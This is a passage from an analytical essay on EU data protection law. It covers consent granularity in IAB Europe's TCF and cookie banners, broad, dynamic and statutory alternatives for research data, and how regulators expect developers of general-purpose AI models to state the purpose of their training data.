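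Some of the purposes are precise. For example, the framework separates creating an advertising profile from using one, and IAB Europe's *Transparency & Consent Framework Policies* (2026) permit both only with consent. "Develop and improve services" is more doubtful because it is close to "improving users' experience", which the Article 29 Working Party called too vague without more detail. IAB Europe also explains that Purpose 1, storing or reading information on a device, is not a data processing purpose, although the software treats it as one. Célestin Matte, Cristiana Santos and Nataliia Bielova concluded in *Purposes in IAB Europe's TCF* (2020) that several purposes in the versions they examined might not be specific or explicit enough. IAB Europe has since added plainer wording and examples, and in July 2026 it announced further standard explanations for its features.

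In 2022 the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000, finding among other things that the framework's descriptions were too generic for people to understand what they were accepting. IAB Europe appealed, and the Brussels Market Court referred questions to the CJEU. *IAB Europe* (2024) held that a TC String is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that IAB Europe can be a joint controller for the recording of preferences, because it sets the rules with its members, but is not automatically responsible for what they later do with the data.

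In May 2025 the Market Court annulled the authority's decision for procedural reasons but ruled on the substance itself. It confirmed IAB Europe's joint responsibility for the strings, rejected its responsibility for the later advertising, and kept the fine. IAB Europe reports in *TCF 2025 Wrapped & What's Coming Up for the Year Ahead* (2026) that a further ruling in January 2026 annulled the authority's approval of a plan to repair the framework. The authority must decide again, based on IAB Europe's narrower responsibility. Whoever writes a standard list of permitted uses may therefore share legal responsibility for recording people's choices, without being responsible for every company that ignores those choices.

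Many websites and companies ignore people's consent choices. In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020), Matte, Bielova and Santos tested 560 websites in depth and found at least one suspected violation on 54% of them. In their crawls, 141 sites recorded agreement before the visitor had chosen anything, and 27 recorded it after the visitor had refused.

Withdrawing consent is no more reliable. *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) covers 281 websites that use the framework. On 22, the stored record still showed consent after the user had withdrawn it, and 101 did not tell the companies that had received the consent about the withdrawal. A choice on one website can also affect another. For *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025), researchers accepted banners on half of a list of more than 20,000 domains and then visited the other half. Around 50% of these websites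 sent trackers at least one cookie from the earlier visits before the visitor had agreed to anything there.

*One String to Rule Them All* (2026) examined a related American system and found in one crawl that 82.7% of advertisers never received a consent string. All these studies observe what browsers store and send, so they cannot show whether a company that received a correct refusal obeyed it.

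### The arithmetic of granularity

A person asked about each of a controller's *n* purposes makes *n* decisions, with 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers. Three purposes give 8 combinations, and the framework's 11 give 2,048. Some combinations are equivalent in practice. Purpose 4, using a profile to select advertisements, also requires a legal basis for Purpose 2, selecting them with limited data. Allowing Purpose 4 but objecting to Purpose 2 therefore has the same effect as refusing both, which leaves 1,536 distinct combinations.

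Dividing consent by recipient as well as purpose makes the numbers much larger. A person who could set each of *n* purposes separately for each of *m* companies would make *n* × *m* decisions, with 2ⁿᵐ possible results. Planet49's lottery linked to a list of 57 sponsors and partners, each with its own "Unsubscribe" link. With the framework's 11 purposes, a list of that length would require 627 decisions. These would take about 21 minutes at two seconds each, and the number of possible results would have 189 digits.

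The framework reduces the number of decisions by listing purposes and companies separately. With the same numbers, the user would face 68 decisions instead of 627. But she could no longer allow one company only to measure advertisements and another only to build a profile. A website's operator can restrict particular companies to particular purposes, but the user cannot. IAB Europe warns operators that including an unjustifiably large number of companies may prevent people from making informed choices.

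Software can easily record a separate answer for each purpose, since each answer takes only one bit, but people have to read the questions. Adding a purpose makes consent more specific but also less informed, because people are less likely to read a longer list. The advertising industry's compromise is to group purposes into "stacks", one of which puts personalised advertising and content, measurement, audience research and service development under a single heading. This is easy to read, but it brings back much of the bundling that granular consent was meant to prevent.

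By analogy, the choices in a permission for AI outputs would also multiply. If the permission distinguished three kinds of user, three groups of people affected, three functions and three levels of consequence, there would be 81 contexts of use to allow or refuse.

### How banner design changes the answer

Small changes to a consent banner can matter more than the purposes it describes. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on privacy regulation, reports that removing the refuse button from the first screen raises consent by 20 to 30 percentage points. Rewording the buttons often has no significant effect. One experiment behind this result, in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Midas Nouwens and colleagues, 2020), had only 40 participants. In that experiment, removing the refuse button raised consent by 22 to 23 points, while showing more detailed choices on the first screen lowered it by 8 to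 20 points.

Christine Utz and colleagues studied more than 80,000 visitors to a German website for *(Un)informed Consent* (2019). Visitors were more willing to accept tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% would agree to third-party cookies if every box started empty. This could mean that people do not want tracking, or that they won't spend time ticking boxes for something that does not help them. Either way, a company that gets high consent rates from one large "accept" button has learned little about what its visitors want.

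Design can also push people towards refusal. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025, first published in 2021) describes two online experiments. In the first, most of the 228 participants agreed to everything, whether or not the banner steered them. In the second, which had 255 participants, the banners steered people towards refusal, and agreement fell by 40.7%, to 53.2% of decisions. Participants felt more in control when one option was harder to reach, which suggests that feeling in control is poor evidence of a free choice.

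A larger experiment examined whether these effects last. In *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions* (2024), Nataliia Bielova and colleagues tested six banner designs on 3,947 people in France. Highlighting the refuse button substantially affected participants' decisions, and the first design still influenced them when they later saw neutral banners.

These experiments probably underestimate fatigue. In an earlier survey cited in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025), Bielova warned that many studies have small samples and participants who click "accept" out of habit. The EDPB calls the problem click fatigue and accepts that people stop reading requests when they see too many. Websites contribute to it. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study of 500 leading German sites in which 86% of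 those that let visitors refuse still nudged them towards accepting.

### The cookie rules in the Digital Omnibus

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the Council's position of October 2026 would require websites to let visitors refuse with one click and to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months. Someone who always refuses on 50 regularly visited websites could therefore face up to 150 requests a year instead of 100, if each site remembers her answer.

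The Council would also remove some consent requests. A website would not need consent to count its own visitors anonymously or to measure advertisements that relate only to the page on display. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that cookies that limit how often someone sees an advertisement would be exempt too. Tracking people across websites would still require consent.

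None of this is law. Cornelißen expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Because the rules would remain in a directive, member states would then have 24 months after it takes effect to change their own laws. The four-month limit depends on how a website describes its purposes. A website that splits "advertising" into two purposes may claim to have a new question to ask.

The Council dropped the more ambitious part of the Commission's plan, which would have let people set their choices once, in the browser, and required websites to obey the resulting signal. Critics told Euronews (2026) that this could create new gatekeepers, and opponents in the industry argue that one setting for every website does not amount to specific or informed consent. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that nineteen organisations want the signals restored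 and made binding for each controller and each purpose. That would answer much of the objection about specificity. The EDPB has also accepted browser settings as a possible solution, if they distinguish between purposes and name the controllers. noyb expects the Council's decision to mean billions of extra clicks a year for Europeans.

### Does granular consent only shift the burden?

The American law professor Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that people cannot manage their privacy one decision at a time. Too many organisations hold their data, and the harm often comes from combining pieces that seemed harmless when people gave them away. On this view, granular consent makes the problem worse, because it gives people more questions to answer and lets companies blame them for their answers.

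The evidence on banners supports much of this objection. Nobody can sensibly assess 57 companies before entering a lottery, and better wording would not change that. But much of the burden comes from companies that make refusal difficult or keep asking until people agree. The GDPR puts most of the work on companies, which must separate the purposes, explain them, prove that people agreed, treat inaction as refusal, and keep providing the service to those who refuse.

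When those duties are met, granular consent lets people keep a benefit without accepting every use of their data that comes with it. The EDPB describes a landowner who needs permits from a municipality and a province. She may let them merge her files to avoid duplicate paperwork, or refuse and still have both applications processed. She understands the choice and already deals with both bodies, and either answer is reasonable. Each authority must also keep a record of what she agreed to, so a regulator can later check whether it did anything beyond that.

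Online advertising has few of these advantages. It is better there to ask people for consent less often, by exempting harmless purposes and banning those that people should not have to refuse. Consent would then cover only the uses on which people reasonably differ. A browser could send a person's answer automatically, but regulators would still have to punish companies that ignore it.

A user cannot consent on behalf of other people, however well the request for consent is designed. If she lets an AI assistant read her messages to draft replies, it will also read messages from her friends, whose names and secrets may appear in the drafts. The company needs another legal basis for using her friends' data, and any limit that protects them has to come from the law or from the company's own rules.

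## What the law does when future research uses are unknown

Granular consent requires someone to list the purposes in advance, which medical researchers often can't do. A hospital that freezes a blood sample today may want to use it in fifteen years to study a disease nobody has described yet. To allow for this, the GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the data's original purpose, and it lets people consent to an area of research rather than a single project. A newer EU law on health data relies instead on a list of permitted purposes and a permit for each project.

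These rules legally bind anyone who uses personal data for research, but they are only an analogy for AI outputs that contain no personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* are the fullest official explanation of the GDPR's research rules. The EDPB adopted them on 15 April 2026 as a draft for public consultation, so the details may change.

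### Research as a compatible purpose

Under Article 5(1)(b), later use for scientific research is not incompatible with the original purpose if the controller adopts suitable safeguards, such as pseudonymisation. The EDPB concludes that researchers can skip the five-factor compatibility test. Its example is a private institute that collected public social media posts to study how people write a dialect. The institute now wants to use the posts to develop a spelling app and then study whether the app's users write better over time. It does not have to show that the old and new purposes are linked. It must still weigh its legitimate interest against the interests of the people who wrote the posts, but the EDPB gives research significant weight.

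The presumption does not apply in reverse, so a company that collected data for research must carry out the test before using them for advertising. Researchers still need a legal basis and, for health data, an exception under Article 9.

Researchers may also keep data for longer. A university may keep data from a finished study for later ones, whereas Digi broke the law by keeping its test database after it had corrected the errors. If the university cannot yet describe the later studies, it can name an area of research, but the EDPB does not accept storage for "generic scientific research purposes". The EDPB expects the controller to explain how it intends to use the data and to review regularly whether it still needs them, but does not require a complete research plan.

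### What counts as research

Because the presumption removes a test, organisations have a reason to call their work research. The EDPB's draft lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is research: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiable results, independence, the aim of contributing to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways. If an activity meets all six, the EDPB presumes that it is research. Otherwise the controller has to justify calling it research.

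A company's work can count as scientific research. One of the EDPB's examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits the project to an ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. A retailer's analysis of its customers' purchases to plan its marketing does not count, because the retailer's own marketing staff do the work, nobody outside the company sees the results, and the only aim is commercial.

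The Digital Omnibus would make the presumption more explicit in the GDPR. Under the Commission's proposal, further processing for research would automatically be compatible with the original purpose, according to the law firm William Fry's *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). A compromise text that the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated in June 2026 would also make the Article 6(4) test unnecessary for research. The change would be small because the EDPB already reads the current wording this way.

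The Omnibus would also define scientific research, which could matter much more. The Commission's definition covers technological development and allows commercial aims, according to *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026). The European Parliament's two lead negotiators have proposed opposing alternatives. Aura Salla's follows the OECD's approach to research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's is limited to autonomous work in the public interest. Some members want to confirm that building and testing AI systems can be research, and others want to exclude such work from the definition.

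If ordinary AI development counted as research, a company could train a model on data it had collected for another purpose without considering whether its customers would expect that, though it would still need a legal basis. The research association Science Europe published its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* on 27 November 2026, before negotiations between the Parliament and the Council had begun. It asks legislators to define research by its methods rather than by its expected contribution to innovation.

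### How broad consent works

The GDPR mentions broad consent only in its preamble, in Recital 33. People may consent to certain areas of scientific research, because researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect the data. The researchers must follow recognised ethical standards, and people should be able to agree to only some areas or parts of a project. But a recital cannot override a law's articles, and Article 6 still requires consent to "one or more specific purposes". The EDPB therefore says that controllers cannot use broad consent to avoid specifying a purpose.

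Before collecting any data, the controller has to name an area of research more specific than "scientific research". The EDPB accepts a field, such as medical research in oncology or sociological research in criminology, or an expected outcome, such as genetic research to find better treatments. The description must be specific enough for the controller to work out which data it needs and for people to understand what they are agreeing to. The draft does not specify how wide an area may be. A controller that wants flexibility will probably choose the widest area that a regulator might accept, as companies do with ordinary purposes.

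After researchers plan a project but before they start it, the controller checks whether it falls within the area covered by the original consent. The controller also checks whether the people who consented would reasonably expect the project, consulting groups that represent them if possible. Research that takes an unforeseen direction can continue under the original consent if it meets both conditions.

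A dispute in the United States shows the need for both checks. From 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who understood that the research was about diabetes. The consent form referred to the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migrations. Schizophrenia research arguably fell within the form's wording, but many members had not expected it. In 2010 the university settled with 41 members for $700,000.

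The EDPB also requires safeguards to make up for the missing detail. The controller should publish information about each project, for example on a website, and let people ask for updates, so that they can withdraw if they dislike what they read. It should also consider further measures:

- an independent data trustee, who controls access to the data;
- an expiry date for the consent;
- an oversight body that reviews each proposed project and may include a representative of the participants;
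- a tool with which people can accept or refuse individual projects.

The controller does not need all of these, and an existing ethics board may provide enough oversight.

Broad consent under the GDPR is different from consent to take part in a study. Medical ethics and some laws require researchers to ask people before enrolling them, even if the legal basis for using their data is the public interest rather than consent. So if a patient signs a consent form and later leaves the study, the researchers may still be allowed to keep some of her data.

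### The hospital network

The EDPB's main example is a network of university hospitals that shares patients' treatment data with researchers. The hospitals ask for broad consent during treatment, when nobody knows which projects will follow. The consent covers a broad range of medical disciplines, all named on the form. It is not limited to one disease, because some researchers study patients who have several. If the network adds another discipline, it informs patients and asks whether they agree.

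The data are pseudonymised and stay in a federated database, in which each hospital keeps its own part. An independent ethics committee must approve each project, and researchers must accept strict terms of use. The network publishes every project on a website and sends details to patients who subscribe to a newsletter.

The five-year limit in the full example applies to collecting new data, although the EDPB's short summary, *Scientific research* (2026), describes it as a limit on the validity of consent. Suppose a patient consents in March 2027. The hospitals can add data from her treatment until March 2032, and researchers can use those data for a longer period that the network has specified in advance. If she returns in May 2032, the hospital must ask whether it may add data for another five years. If she refuses, the earlier data stay available unless she withdraws her consent.

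Under this arrangement, patients who keep coming to the hospital are reminded of a choice they may have forgotten, without being asked about every project. Patients who never return get no reminder and have to rely on the website, the newsletter and the ethics committee.

### When researchers have to ask again

With dynamic consent, people first agree to the projects or stages that researchers can already describe, and researchers ask again whenever they plan something new. In *Dynamic Consent* (2015), Jane Kaye and colleagues proposed doing this through an online account, so that participants could see how researchers were using their data and change their choices.

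A controller can combine the two kinds of consent. Under the EDPB's draft, a controller that started with broad consent should switch to dynamic consent if a project falls outside the agreed area or people's reasonable expectations. Under this approach, the Havasupai researchers would have had to ask participants before studying migration. The EDPB also considers dynamic consent suitable for long studies where researchers regularly meet participants, because they can ask more easily and both sides' interests may change.

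Broad consent and dynamic consent treat people who do not answer very differently. A participant who gave broad consent and ignores every newsletter stays in the database, and new projects can use her data. A participant who ignores a request for dynamic consent is left out of the new project, because silence is not consent under the GDPR. Her earlier consent still covers the earlier project.

### What participants accept and how they respond

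Most people in surveys accept broad consent. *One-Time General Consent for Research on Biological Samples* (David Wendler, 2006) reviewed 30 studies and found that 79% to 95% of people were willing to consent once and let ethics committees decide on later projects. *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research* (Saskia Sanderson and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger experiment that tested whether narrower consent would attract more people. In it, 13,000 patients of American health systems each received one of three descriptions of a biobank, a store of samples and data for research, at random. One biobank let people choose between types of research, and the other two asked for broad consent. About 66% were willing to join, with no significant difference between the groups.

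These answers were hypothetical, and only 16% of the people invited completed the survey. Actual participation depends heavily on how researchers ask and what they ask for. Linus Johnsson and colleagues found in a 2008 study of Swedish biobanks that only about one patient in 690 refused to let a hospital store or use a sample from routine care. UK Biobank, which asks for broad consent to health-related research, recruited about 5.5% of the 9.2 million people it invited. It also asked them to travel to an assessment centre and give blood, so the low rate does not show that people objected to broad consent. The volunteers were healthier and less deprived than the general population, which limits what researchers can infer from them.

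People who accept broad consent may still object to particular uses. Tom Tomlinson and colleagues surveyed 1,599 American adults for *Moral Concerns and the Willingness to Donate to a Research Biobank* (2015). About 68% were willing to donate samples for any research the biobank approved, but fewer were willing when the researchers described some morally contested uses. So a high rate of consent to "medical research" is weak evidence that people accept everything the term covers.

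Researchers in several studies have gone back to participants to ask permission for a new use of their samples or data. In northern Sweden, Birgitta Stegmayr and Kjell Asplund asked 1,409 people for permission to do genetic research on blood they had given about a decade earlier, and 93% agreed. In *Glad You Asked* (2010), Evette Ludman and colleagues report that 86% of the 1,340 people they asked in an American study agreed to have their data put in a federal database. In a follow-up survey of 365 people who had agreed, 90% said it was important that the researchers had asked, so people can want a say in a use even when they are content with it.

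The default also affects how many people remain. In 2002 researchers at the Norwegian health study HUNT wrote to about 61,000 participants about new genetic research and let them withdraw, and about 2% did so. In Ludman's American study, 14% of the people asked did not agree. The groups and requests differed, but part of the gap is probably because the HUNT researchers kept people who did not reply, while the American researchers needed a yes.

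Small losses can add up over repeated requests. If 86% of participants agreed to each of five requests, and each answer was independent of the others, 47% would agree to all five. In practice the same people often refuse or fail to reply, so the loss would be smaller. The remaining participants may also become less typical with each request.

There is less evidence on dynamic consent over many years. The CHRIS study in South Tyrol used it to recruit 13,393 adults between 2011 and 2018, so a large study can run this way. But CHRIS had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of them would have joined or stayed under broad consent. It also recruited from one alpine valley, where researchers could build a relationship with residents that would be hard to match in a national database.

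Requests for consent tend to miss the people least able to answer. Jack Tu and colleagues studied a Canadian stroke registry in *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (2004). In its second phase, the registry enrolled only about half of the eligible patients. Of those enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the rest, so a researcher who relied on the registry would have seriously underestimated the death rate among stroke patients.

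The EDPB's draft could produce the same distortion. In one of its examples, an institute studies how public authorities treat people with a neurological disease, and it excludes anyone too ill to consent freely. The exclusion protects those patients from pressure, but the study will miss the people who may have the most trouble with the authorities.

### Can people consent to uses nobody knows yet?

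Ethicists disagree about whether broad consent is informed consent. Björn Hofmann argued in *Broadening Consent—and Diluting Ethics?* (2009) that consent becomes less informed as it becomes broader. A patient cannot weigh the risks of a project that nobody has designed. On this view, calling broad consent informed gives researchers moral authority they have not earned.

Mark Sheehan replied to this kind of objection in *Can Broad Consent Be Informed Consent?* (2011), arguing that people can make an autonomous choice to let others decide for them. Someone who gives broad consent can choose to trust a biobank and its procedures, knowing that she will not choose the projects herself. Mats Hansson and colleagues had already argued in *Should Donors Be Allowed to Give Broad Consent to Future Biobank Research?* (2006) that broad consent is valid if the biobank keeps personal information safe, donors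 can withdraw, and an ethics board approves new studies.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that no consent is fully specific, because a description always leaves something out. A patient who agrees to an operation does not know every movement the surgeon will make, but she knows what the operation is meant to achieve. A biobank donor may not know whether her sample will help to develop a cancer drug or trace her ancestors' migrations.

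Sheehan has the better argument about whether broad consent can be valid, but that argument makes consent depend on facts outside the consent form. A donor who trusts a procedure needs to know who approves projects, which projects they must reject and what would happen if the biobank got a new owner. If the ethics board rarely refuses anything, or a new owner replaces it, she is no longer relying on the procedure she was told about. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and put the data of about 15 million customers up for sale. Many had agreed to let the company use their data for research, but they had not chosen the next owner.

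### Criticism of the EDPB's draft

Academics and companies criticised the draft during the 2026 consultation. Sant, Bajada and colleagues (2026), academics with experience of brain imaging, warn in *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB Guidelines 1/2026* against demanding so much information that broad consent becomes dynamic consent. They point out that project registers and notification systems cost money every year, which a national biobank can absorb more easily than a regional hospital or a student project. They also fear that institutions will set up oversight bodies that duplicate the work of ethics committees.

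The draft partly answers these objections. It does not require fresh consent for projects within the agreed area, and an existing ethics board may be enough. But it mixes duties with suggestions, and a cautious university lawyer may treat all of them as compulsory. Sant and colleagues ask the EDPB to separate the two. They also propose a short record for each project, covering the original area, its link with the new project, changes in risk and who approved access. This would be cheaper than a separate legal assessment, and a regulator could check it.

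The critics also argue that the EDPB weakens Recital 50 by asking researchers to check whether the old legal basis suits the new use. They are right that this makes the presumption less useful in practice, but the check is justified where the original basis was consent to something else.

CIPL's *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2026) focuses on the six factors. CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton and receives funding from more than 80 companies. It argues that EU law already defines research broadly, and that peer review, publication and independence fit universities better than companies. It also argues that regulators are poorly placed to judge whether research will benefit society, especially when researchers don't know what they'll find. These points have some merit, but the factors prevent a company from avoiding the compatibility test by calling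 its product development research.

CIPL points out a more practical conflict. The EDPB suggests that researchers who plan long studies should keep contact details so that they can inform participants, but researchers who want to protect privacy often delete names and addresses as soon as they can. Someone must therefore be able to identify participants in order to keep them informed, though this could be a trustee who holds the contact details separately from the research data.

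### The European Health Data Space

Regulation (EU) 2025/327 on the European Health Data Space, or EHDS, relies less on individual decisions. It requires hospitals and other holders of health data to make certain data available for secondary use, meaning purposes other than the patient's own care, without the patient having to consent first. Anyone who wants the data must show an official health data access body that the project fits one of the purposes in the Regulation.

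Article 53 lists those purposes, which include public health, policymaking, official statistics, teaching, health research and improving care. Research includes developing products and training or testing algorithms, including AI systems. Only public bodies may use the data for the first three purposes. A company can therefore apply to use the data to train software that detects tumours, but not for policymaking.

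Article 54 prohibits other uses even if an applicant could present them as beneficial. Nobody may use the data to make decisions that harm people, to exclude them from insurance or credit, to set worse terms for them, or to advertise to them. The article also bans using the data to develop harmful products, such as illegal drugs, tobacco products and weapons. These prohibitions concern what the data user does and to whom, so they come closer than the GDPR's broad category of research to regulating a context of use.

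Under Article 68, each project that needs data about individuals requires a permit. The access body checks whether the purpose is on the Article 53 list, whether the applicant needs the requested data and has suitable expertise, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. A permit can last up to ten years, and the body can extend it once by up to ten more. The user may process the data only for the purposes in the permit. The list lets the hospital collect data without knowing the research purpose, but a researcher must still specify one before gaining access.

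Under Article 73, researchers work with the data in a secure processing environment, which is a controlled computer system. They receive anonymous data if that is enough for the project, and pseudonymised data otherwise. They can download only non-personal data, such as aggregated results. Under Article 61, they must not try to identify patients and must publish their results within 18 months of finishing. If a user breaks the rules, the access body can revoke the permit and exclude the user for up to five years.

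Patients can opt out under Article 71 at any time, without giving a reason, and can later change their minds. An opt-out does not affect permits that the access body has already issued. Member states may also allow public bodies to use the data of people who have opted out for certain important public purposes, subject to safeguards. The Regulation does not require the opt-out to distinguish between purposes, so a patient who accepts university research but objects to commercial product development may have to refuse both.

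An opt-out should produce a larger and more representative dataset than asking for consent. In a British trial that Cornelia Junghans and colleagues published in 2005, 50% of angina patients took part when researchers contacted everyone who had not opted out, compared with 38% when patients had to opt in. But an opt-out system can still lose the public's trust. In June 2021, more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their health records for research and planning after the government announced a new scheme for collecting data from family doctors.

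The EHDS has not yet faced such a test. The Regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029. The rules for some kinds of data, including genomic and clinical trial data, apply from 26 March 2031.

### What takes the place of a specified purpose

| Design | Substitute for a purpose specified at collection | Default for unlisted uses |
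|---|---|---|
| Research presumption | The scientific character of the work, with safeguards | Allowed if it is research, otherwise subject to the compatibility test |
| Broad consent | A named area and a check of each project | Allowed within the area and people's expectations, otherwise ask first |
| Dynamic consent | A new request when researchers know the project | Ask first |
| EHDS | A statutory list, followed by a permit | No permit |

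In all four designs, somebody specifies the purpose later, when a researcher has a project to describe. The designs differ in who then decides whether the project may go ahead. Under the research presumption, the researcher's own institution mainly decides, which makes that design the most open to abuse. Broad consent adds a limit that the participant has accepted, and dynamic consent returns the decision to her. The EHDS gives the decision to a public authority.

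Researchers can ask for consent only if they know whom to ask. Biobanks know whose samples they hold, so they can ask participants again, or at least publish projects where participants can find them. This becomes difficult when researchers have deleted the contact details, and impossible when they never knew who the people were. The European Health Data Space can work without this contact because a legislature grants the permission, but patients must still know that they can opt out.

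Broad consent also needs an ethics board or similar body that reviews each project before it begins and can reject it. Without that review, consent to a named area of research is only consent to a broad purpose. A board can do this because research is organized into projects, each with a plan and a person in charge. It could not review every query doctors run on a database during an ordinary working day.

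The last condition is that researchers belong to a bounded profession. They have qualifications and employers, depend on journals and funders, and can lose access to data they need for their careers. These pressures do not make all researchers honest, but they give them some reason to follow the rules between inspections. The EHDS accepts applicants from outside universities and relies more on permits, secure systems and exclusion. A permission for AI outputs would need substitutes for these conditions wherever anyone can be a user and no one reviews the use beforehand.

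## How developers state a purpose for a general-purpose model

A medical researcher can wait until a project exists before stating its purpose, but the developer of a general-purpose model collects and trains on personal data long before its customers decide how to use the model. The GDPR still requires a specified purpose when the data is collected, so regulators have let developers describe the model and its abilities instead of its eventual uses.

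Developers have a legal duty to state a purpose if their training data include personal data, as the data for practically every large language model do. The stated purpose limits how the developer uses the training data but does not by itself limit how anyone uses the outputs, so it is only an analogy for limits on output use.

### Type of system and foreseeable capabilities

The CNIL distinguishes between developers who know what their system will be used for and those who do not. If an organisation collects photos of trains with passengers on board to train software that measures crowding, that use also determines the purpose of the training. The organisation must still analyse training and use separately, with a legal basis, notice and retention period for each. A system with several known uses can have several purposes.

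If the uses are undecided, the statement must name both the type of system and the functions and capabilities that the developer can reasonably foresee. The CNIL gives these examples:

| Stated purpose | CNIL's view |
|---|---|
| A large language model that can answer questions, write text and code, translate, summarise, correct and classify text, and analyse feelings | Adequate |
| A voice recognition model that can identify a speaker and the speaker's language, age and gender | Adequate |
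| A computer vision model that can detect vehicles, pedestrians, street furniture and road signs | Adequate |
| A generative AI model | Inadequate: no capabilities |
| Developing and improving an AI system | Inadequate: neither type nor capabilities |
| A model to identify a person's age | Inadequate: no type |

The last example is odd because someone whose photo is in the dataset learns more about what might happen to her from "identify a person's age" than from a list of things a language model does with text. The voice recognition model passes, although its purpose covers both a bank recognising customers and the police recognising an anonymous caller.

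The CNIL also recommends some details that it does not require. A developer should mention the riskiest capabilities it can foresee, such as those that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and the conditions of use as far as it knows them. It can also list functions that the design rules out. For example, a vision system may be too slow to detect anything in real time, or a classifier may have no category for emotions. People can learn more about use from these exclusions than from the required details, because a system that can't work in real time can't be used to monitor a crowd as it moves.

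Developers discover some of a model's capabilities only in testing, so these are hard to foresee. The CNIL accepts that a developer may define the limits of its system more precisely after the tests. But in *Digi* the CJEU required controllers to identify their purposes no later than when they collect the data. For example, a developer might train a model to translate and then find that it can guess where an author grew up. Reusing the training data to improve that ability would serve a new purpose, so the developer would have to apply the compatibility test.

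A developer might try to avoid this by calling its work research, for which the CNIL accepts a less precise purpose. The CNIL presumes that a university or public research centre is doing research. A privately funded company normally has to show that its project is new, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic and reproducible. A company would find it hard to show that training the next version of a commercial chatbot meets all five.

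### A separate purpose for each stage

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence* treats building a store of scraped data, developing a model from it and developing an application on top of the model as different purposes, even if one company does all three. That document was a consultation, but the ICO kept the position in its December 2024 response.

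The stages of developing a model use different data for different reasons. A company may train a model on web pages and then adapt it with a client's customer correspondence to answer customer emails. If the company records the purpose of both stages as "AI development", it cannot check whether it needs the correspondence or tell the client's customers why it holds their correspondence.

The ICO also expects a developer training a second model on the same data to ask whether the new model is compatible with the original reason for collecting the data, and what the people concerned could reasonably expect when the processing began. This is easier for a company whose own users wrote the text. A company that scraped it from strangers can publish prominent notices or anonymise the data, but it has little evidence of what they expected.

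The ICO warns that a developer who states a purpose as broad as "processing data for the purpose of developing a generative AI model" will have difficulty, because the developer could not show why it needs particular kinds of personal data. The ICO admits that purposes are harder to define early in a model's life, but it still wants developers to consider the model's functions and the types of deployment it could lead to. The CNIL's mandatory test does not mention types of deployment.

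### What the EDPB adds

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish data protection authority, treats the separation of development and deployment purposes as a case-by-case question, whereas the ICO applies a fixed division. The EDPB's position on how to describe the purpose of development is close to the CNIL's. It expects developers to state the type of model, its expected functions and whatever they already know about the context of deployment. For example, a developer that has signed a contract with a chain of hospitals should state that hospitals will use its model.

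In the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (consultation draft, 7 July 2026), the paragraph on purpose limitation only repeats the rule and refers readers to Opinion 28/2024. The draft gives more guidance on legitimate interest. If nobody has decided how a general-purpose model will be used, the EDPB recommends that the developer state the objective of developing it, including whether that objective is commercial, public or scientific and whether it is internal or external to the organisation.

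The EDPB distinguishes a company's interest, which is the broader benefit it seeks, from its purpose, which is the specific aim of the processing. A company may have an interest in selling an assistant to law firms, while its purpose in processing scraped text is to train a model that can draft and summarise. Knowing the interest helps a regulator judge whether the processing is justified, but an interest described only as "commercial" covers nearly everything a company might sell.

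The purpose should also determine what data the developer collects. The EDPB distinguishes targeted scraping, which might take only pages in one language or on one topic, from untargeted scraping, in which a crawler follows every link it finds. A developer that scrapes without criteria may barely know whose data it has. The draft tells developers to set precise criteria before they start, filter out unnecessary categories such as bank transactions and location data, and avoid sites that are used mainly by children or that clearly oppose scraping.

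These instructions work well for a narrow model. A developer building a model to translate patents has no reason to scrape a forum about divorce. But the forum is useful for a model meant to answer questions on any subject, because people ask about divorce. That model's developer can still remove names and telephone numbers, though the purpose gives almost no reason to leave out a topic.

### One statement, tested four ways

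Suppose a developer announces that it is collecting text from the web "to develop a language model that can answer questions, summarise and translate".

| Guidance | What the statement provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CNIL | The type of system and three capabilities | Any other capability the developer can foresee, such as writing code |
| ICO | A purpose for developing the model | Separate purposes for the store of scraped data and for each application, and some thought about deployments |
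| EDPB, Opinion 28/2024 | The type of model and its expected functions | Any context of deployment the developer already knows |
| EDPB, Guidelines 03/2026 | A basis for choosing what to scrape | Whether the objective is commercial, public or scientific, and internal or external |

The statement would probably satisfy the CNIL if the list is accurate. It resembles the CNIL's example of an adequate purpose for a language model, though it is shorter. The ICO would want more, since the statement leaves out what the developer will build with the model.

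The statement excludes some uses of the scraped text, such as compiling profiles of the people who wrote it, selling it to an advertising company or training a system that recognises writers by their style. Each of these would be a new purpose, and most would fail the compatibility test because nobody posting on a forum expects them. Code is a borderline case. If the developer knows that the scraped pages contain programs and that the model will learn to write them, it should say so.

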